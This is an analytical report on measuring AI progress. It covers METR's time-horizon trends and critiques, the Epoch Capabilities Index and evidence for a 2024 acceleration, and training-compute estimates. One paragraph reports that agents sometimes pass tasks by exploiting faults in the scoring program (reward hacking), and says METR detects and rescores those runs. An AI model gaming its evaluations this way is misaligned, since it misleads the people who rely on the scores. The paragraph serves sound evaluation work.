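| Models included | Test | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
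| 2019 to early 2025 | original | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | enlarged, with older values for the first three models | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | original | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | enlarged | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | original | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

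On the enlarged test, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 a year when measured from 2019, and by a factor of 17 a year when measured from 2024. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 13 hours at the slower rate and about 300 hours at the faster one.

Part of the difference probably reflects a real acceleration. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models. Estimates over such short windows vary a lot. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives around 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. Results on several different measures are a better test of whether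 progress sped up.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's enlarged test cut it from 165 to 131 days, even though most of the models were the same. The new test lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new test better overall.

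METR also corrected its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. The original calculation penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. All the values in the 2025 paper and the January comparison, including all the doubling times in the table above, are from before the correction. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from after it.

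The correction changes the growth rate much less than it changes the newest horizons. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, while horizons doubled six times between GPT-4o's five minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. The corrected doubling time since 2024 should therefore be only several percent longer than 89 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, implies about tenfold growth a year.

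### Few long tasks and noisy human times

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails, and it is running out of tasks that models usually fail. The enlarged test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and why METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee reports that METR staff urged people not to read too much into the Claude Opus 4.6 result, and that one of them, David Rein, stressed how noisy it was.

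The human times are noisy as well. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

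A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Removing the RE-Bench tasks caused nearly all of that drop. Claude Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and a fourth 86% of the time, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had never passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem in RE-Bench.

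Oddly, failing very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so occasional failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

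METR responds that the reasonable alternatives mostly lower the recent 50% horizons but generally keep them within the published intervals. This is true, but the intervals are so wide that staying inside them is easy. The effect on dates better shows how much these problems matter. With the noise adjustment and only the private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, a little over one doubling below the published value. That difference equals three to five months of progress at the rates measured since 2023 and 2024. An error of that size could create a false appearance of a sudden jump between two models, but it could not produce the rise from minutes to hours.

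Cheating adds further uncertainty. An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review them and change scores where necessary. The published horizon thus depends partly on which tricks the reviewers count as cheating. Because there are so few long tasks, their decisions on a handful of runs could affect a leading model's horizon as much as the four RE-Bench tasks affected that of Claude Opus 4.6.

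### Clean tasks and people without context

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its figures for how long humans take come from a very small, biased sample. The tasks are indeed tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

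Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this tidiness by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, used up a limited resource or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves, and they showed no plateau on the messier half. These results support the trend in time horizons more strongly than the horizons themselves. Even the messier half had automatic scoring, and METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

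The November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but research ordinarily involves both choosing what to test and judging arguments, and both are hard to score automatically.

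Another problem is that the people METR times are new to the code they work on. Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR acknowledges this and advises readers to treat a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

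If lack of context made every task take people ten times as long, the doubling time would not change. Horizons measured against people who had the context would all be ten times shorter, or 3.3 doublings, which would delay each milestone by about 10 months at the 89-day rate or 21 months at the 196-day rate. The doubling time would change if the factor differed between short and long tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, has time estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, the doubling time was about 70 days, half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. The estimates were especially far below contractors' times for the easiest repairs, which probably made weaker models look worse and growth look faster.

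Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. From the models' scores on a combined benchmark index, he would expect 80% horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Those expected horizons are predictions, not METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from errors in the prediction. By an estimate Naam cites, the difference between experts and people without context might account for a factor of up to ten, which still leaves a gap of three or four times.

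Naam also argues that the 80% horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. This claim matters more than the size of the gap, because METR's best defence is that errors in the horizon's level mostly cancel out when calculating its growth rate. But a few months of data from one company can't settle whether METR's growth rate is wrong. As models improve, researchers may also give them messier work, which would hide some of the progress.

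### Success half the time or four times in five

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% horizon does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these models. A system that fails half the time is not much use unless someone checks its results. In the original results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is almost 11 times shorter and about the same as for older models.

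METR replies that the two horizons grow at similar rates, with doubling times in the 2025 paper of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. This is a good answer for the years up to early 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained far more at 50% than at 80%. Some of that difference came from the method. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had lowered 80% horizons, and noisy human times and the curve's poor fit to very short tasks still lower them. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves could raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%, but even doubling Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would give less than an hour.

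Marcus is right that the 80% measure has more room left. Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks, while its 50% horizon had reached the limit of the test.

Higher success rates are much harder to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this estimate is too unreliable to use because it depends almost entirely on a few unexpected failures and the assumed shape of the curve. To measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need many more very short tasks, with reliable human times for each. The series therefore doesn't yet show how quickly AI is approaching the reliability that unsupervised work requires.

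### Other kinds of work

METR's main tasks all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tests whether the pattern holds on other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It uses a version of the method that can work without detailed results for each task. METR reports similar exponential trends at different absolute levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

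Many of these benchmarks have weaker data than the software tasks, so the comparison is stronger evidence that horizons grew in several fields than that they grew at the same speed. A 12-hour horizon in software also gives no direct estimate of the horizon for other tasks, such as running a meeting or driving a car.

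## Many benchmarks on one scale, and the faster rise since 2024

METR can place a task on its scale only after someone has timed people doing it, and nearly all its tasks involve software. Another method needs no timings. It estimates one capability number for each model from existing scores on benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, reading and other subjects. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with funding from DeepMind. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

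By Epoch's measure, the best models have improved roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as they did in the two years before. This comparison requires a scale on which a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement in 2022 as in 2025, which is much harder to build than a ranking.

### From scores to one number

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

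score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, α is large, and the score climbs from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

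Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year on average, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The table shows how scores on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would rise at that steady rate.

| Year | C − D | α × (C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | −4.4 | 1% |
| 1 | −0.55 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 4.4 | 99% |

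Capability rises by the same amount every year, but the score rises by 9 points, then 40, then 40, then 9. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think that progress started slowly, sped up and then levelled off. A rapid rise on a single test, such as the one on FrontierMath Tier 4, is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up.

A benchmark barely distinguishes between models that all score near 0% or all score near 100%, so tracking progress over a long period requires several benchmarks, linked by models with scores on more than one. Suppose a moderate benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 4. A score of 10% then puts a model 0.55 units below a benchmark's difficulty, and 90% puts it 0.55 above. An old model scores 10% on the moderate benchmark. A newer one scores 90% on the moderate benchmark and 10% on the hard one, so it is 1.1 units better than the old model. A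 third model scores 90% on the hard benchmark, so it is 1.1 units better than the second and 2.2 better than the first, even though the first and third have no benchmark in common.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues used a standard least-squares program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the recorded ones, with a small penalty on large values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. The program didn't use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in the results isn't built in.

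The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

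A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The predictions had an average R² of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect fit) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The capability numbers also tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

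The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that a second number captures much of what the capability number misses. Burnham called this second number "Claudiness", and it measures strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

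### The index from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The ECI uses the same equation on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

The table below lists selected models that set a record on release. The scores up to Claude Fable 5 come from a table Epoch AI compiled before changing its method in November 2026. The last two scores, from September, come from Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, which lists work by the statistician who leads the index.

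| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
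| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 164 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

By 17 November 2026 two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

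The record rose about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The index shows no further change of pace in the two years after the 2024 speedup.

The slopes help explain why some benchmarks saturate so quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. At 14 points a year, the best models would take two and a half years to cross that range on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

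Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also rescales tests with known errors, such as the original FrontierMath, so that solving every sound problem counts as 100%. Epoch uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it probably favours recent models slightly, because they tend to have more settings.

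On 4 November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit, which gave a single best value for each capability, difficulty and slope, with a Bayesian one. The new fit starts from very broad assumptions and gives the range of values that fit the scores, so each model gets a probability distribution. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

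The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It expects scores to scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of

2 × s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. At an expected 90% the scatter is 0.6 times s, and at 99% it is 0.2 times s. To enter the index, a model now needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%. Results from tests that are far too easy or too hard for it no longer qualify it.

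The new method shows more accurately how much noise in the scores could affect the results. It also allows direct comparisons between two models, because it estimates their capabilities together. But it uses the same S-shaped curve and depends on the same kind of benchmark collection, and its intervals don't include uncertainty about either. The intervals also describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose own positions have no uncertainty by definition.

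A single number also hides differences that matter to buyers. Epoch calculates separate indices from the mathematics and software benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Fable 5.1 could have ranked first overall if the collection had included more software tests and fewer mathematics tests.

### Evidence for a break in 2024

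Ho and colleagues fitted the record scores with a line that could bend once, and the best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data to December 2025 and found a 90% acceleration, again in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, in October 2024.

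Ho and colleagues also measured how often this method raises a false alarm. They simulated models and benchmarks with a known rate of progress, generated scores from them, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two to three months. When progress had not accelerated, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

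This makes a detection rather weak evidence. If an acceleration and steady progress seemed equally likely beforehand, and the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise the probability of a real one to only 72%. The historical ratio, 1.95, was also below the paper's threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

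The period before the break was also uneven. In Epoch's table to December 2025, the best score rose from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, a rate of about 13 points a year. By the release of Claude 3 Opus a year later, it had risen by less than one more point. The slow average before April 2024 therefore combines a fast climb with a nearly flat year, and one could describe 2024 as a return to the pace of 2022. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other developers needed a year to catch up.

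The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. In that table, GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133. Epoch now leaves out all models from before 2023 because they have too few scores, so its current series begins with GPT-4, just before the flat year. This starting point makes the later rise look more unusual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test and more than one measure. It compares eight curves: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line that may bend once, and five curves that steepen smoothly, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated. A curve with more adjustable parts can always fit past results better, but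 this gives it no advantage in predicting results that weren't used to fit it.

Epoch applied the curves to four measures:

| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | yes |
| Index from WeirdML V2 | no, a single straight line predicted best |

Across the first three, the separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting models, such as using only the main numbered releases of three companies, and its main conclusions held. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. We can't yet tell from the data whether the pace changed once or has been accelerating continuously, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

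WeirdML V2 is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch's first prediction for it used data up to January 2025, four months after o1-preview, so none of the predictions tested whether a trend fitted only to earlier models continued after reasoning models arrived. The first prediction for the ECI used data up to June 2024, before o1-preview.

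The three measures that sped up also overlap. The mathematics index draws on MATH, FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems, all of which are in the ECI. METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks. Most of the ECI comes from other tests, so the agreement is still useful, but it shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

### Reasoning models and other causes

The leading explanation for the faster rise is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them was released, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Scores also jumped at the start, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than three months earlier.

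Reasoning models could have caused the entire change even though the estimated break came in April 2024 and o1-mini in September. The estimate comes from fitting a line that can bend but can't jump, and such a line will misplace a change that includes a jump. Straight lines fitted to Epoch's two series are nearly five points apart in September 2024 and, extended backwards, cross in about February. A line with a single bend would therefore be expected to place it roughly in the first half of 2024.

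Reasoning models probably didn't cause all of the faster rise, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, but by 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That gain came in eight steps, the largest being 2.7 points for a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact rates mean little, but an 11-point rise is hard to explain as noise.

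Epoch points out that, within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning after pretraining and spending more inference compute on each answer, and their models began writing out long chains of reasoning. Longer reasoning can't explain the gains of models that answer directly, but reinforcement learning could explain gains in both kinds of model because it can also improve direct answers.

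The gap between 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models also overstates how much reasoning itself contributed. Once reasoning models took the lead, developers had less reason to push other models to their limit, so those models improved more slowly partly because developers had stopped competing on them.

Ho and colleagues note that their scale leaves out speed and price. The early reasoning model o1 was much slower and more expensive to run than GPT-4o, so part of the jump in late 2024 came from spending more on each answer. The jump is real as a measure of what the best systems can do, but it was smaller for someone with a fixed budget per question.

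Epoch cautions that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. WeirdML V2, which did not speed up, supports this only partly, because it is also a programming test. But it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has focused on other conditions. If so, some of the acceleration comes from models learning to work in the settings that developers train them for.

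### Whether the scale has real units

The case for an acceleration assumes that equal distances on the scale are equal gains in capability. This assumption matters because different measures can rank models the same way but give very different sizes for the gains between them. For example, both METR's 50% time horizon and the ECI are higher for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about twelve, a larger increase in hours than all the progress up to Claude Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same upgrade was worth 5 points, compared with 24 points between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

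The distances between ECI scores come from the curve the index assumes. On any benchmark, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% all count as the same gain in capability. The formula makes these gains equal, and no experiment has shown that they are. Similarly, the convention behind IQ scores makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145.

The same scores fit other scales just as well. Replace each capability C with a new number K = e^C, and each difficulty D with L = e^D. The equation becomes

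score = 1 / (1 + (L / K)^α)

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C is now compound growth of 73% a year in K. One scale shows a straight line and the other an exponential, and no benchmark result could decide between them. The straight line wins only if one insists that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, shifted and stretched along the scale. There is little reason to expect that of tests as different as chess puzzles, science questions and software repairs.

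Epoch AI says in its answers to common questions that the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Its example is that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. It also says that a change in slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down, though the absolute slope means nothing.

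Calling the scale linear amounts to choosing a curve, and K would work equally well. The claim about changes in slope is stronger. A trend that bends sharply on one scale also bends on every smooth alternative, because the conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. Converting C to K, for example, leaves the 1.95 ratio between the slopes at the break unchanged. A different scale can still turn a straight line into a gentle curve, and it is hard to tell a gentle curve from a bend with about two dozen noisy record scores. A sharp break in 2024 would need a cause in that year, either in the models or in the tests.

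The tests changed at about that time. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between existing models, and many of those released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are especially good at. As these tests entered the collection, the meaning of "general capability" may have shifted towards what the new models did best. Their scores would then have risen faster even if their other abilities had not improved any faster.

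The fitting method doesn't fully protect against this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Ten similar reasoning tests therefore count for far more than one. Newer tests may also separate models more sharply. The slope α is supposed to absorb that, but four out of five scores are missing and the curves are only roughly the right shape, so some of the effect could end up in the capability numbers.

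A similar fault could affect METR's time horizons, which combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Long tasks often require many steps to go right in a row, so small gains in reliability can greatly increase the share of tasks a model finishes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%. The trend could therefore steepen when models move from the short set to the longer one. If joining different tests caused the faster rise in both measures, their agreement about 2024 would be a coincidence of test design. However, the short tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4's horizon was already three and a half minutes in March 2023, so METR's move between sets probably came too early to explain a faster rise in 2024.

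Results on older tests are also evidence that the faster rise since 2024 isn't just an artefact of new tests. MATH and ARC-AGI-1 came out years before reasoning models, so they couldn't have been designed to suit them, yet o1 and o3 made large gains on them in 2024. Because these tests favour reasoning, the gains don't show that every ability improved as quickly.

Epoch could check whether the break depends on how the index is built by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, fitting the index with several different curves, or keeping the balance of subjects constant over time. If the break disappeared under any of these checks, the artefact would become the better explanation. If it remained, the case for a real change would be stronger but still incomplete, because old benchmarks become less able to distinguish between the newest models.

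Even a shift towards reasoning might be defensible. If the hardest and most valuable work depends more on reasoning than easier work does, a scale that gives reasoning more weight at the top measures what people want to measure. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because it depends on which abilities one considers important.

An ECI value is easier to defend when converted back into expected benchmark scores. A model at 150 should get about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Researchers can test these predictions, which are the same whether the scale is C or K.

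## Records of training compute and chip supply

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it measures an input to AI development, while benchmark scores, time horizons and the ECI measure what the resulting systems can do. Unlike the ECI, it has a real unit, since 10^24 FLOP is ten times as many operations as 10^23. The unit has changed a little because newer chips often do arithmetic with fewer digits. A bigger problem is that most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

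### Two ways to estimate compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can count the operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple rule for transformers. For each token, the network multiplies a number by every parameter and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, and takes about twice as many operations. The total is six per parameter per token:

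training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Researchers can also start from the hardware, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

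Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch AI estimates that it is 30–50% for large training runs. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The two methods can agree closely. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, took between five and six days to train on two graphics chips. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which appeared in 2018 as *AI and Compute*, assumed 33% utilisation:

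2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting the operations gave 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

Some of OpenAI's estimates needed much more guesswork. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI knew how long a research version had trained on 96 chips. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied its figure for the research version by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, so the true factor could have been three times larger or smaller.

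Estimates also differ in what they count as part of a model. OpenAI estimated that the 2014 translation model by Sutskever and colleagues took 7 or 8 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI's database lists 5.6 × 10^19. The model combined the predictions of five networks, and counting all five instead of one probably explains most of the gap.

Researchers have to infer chip numbers and running times for closed models from indirect evidence, and sometimes they can't. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. A threefold error in a compute estimate is equivalent to 1.6 doublings, which barely affects a growth rate measured over 20 doublings but can easily reverse the order of two models from the same year.

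### The largest training runs from 2014 to 2025

The table lists the model with the most training compute from each year in Epoch AI's database, which runs to September 2025.

| Year | Model | Developer | Field | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | SNM-skip | Google | language | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | games | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| 2016 | GNMT | Google | translation | 6.6 × 10^21 |
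| 2017 | JFT | Google and Carnegie Mellon University | vision | 8.4 × 10^20 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | vision | 8.7 × 10^21 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | games | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | language | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B | Google | language | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | language and images | 5.0 × 10^25 |
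| 2024 | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B | OpenAI; Meta | language (GPT-4o also images and sound) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | language, images and speech | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of 1.7 million in the 10.6 years from SNM-skip to Grok 4, or 3.9 times a year, doubling every six months. The total factor depends heavily on the starting model. It is about 9 million when measured from the 2014 translation model and 330 million from the image classifier GoogLeNet.

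Growth was also uneven. The largest models of 2017 and 2024 used less compute than those of the year before, and the largest model of 2025 used 13 times as much as that of 2024.

### How estimates of the trend changed

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It was based on 15 well-known systems, chosen partly because they used a lot of compute for their time.

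*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems and found slower growth. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The doubling time then fell to about six months as deep learning took off. A group of much larger models began to appear in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

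The table compares these results with Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Where a source gives only a growth rate or only a doubling time, the other is calculated from it.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 selected systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all | 1952–2010 | 1.5 times | 21.3 months |
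| Sevilla and colleagues | regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | all notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at each date | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

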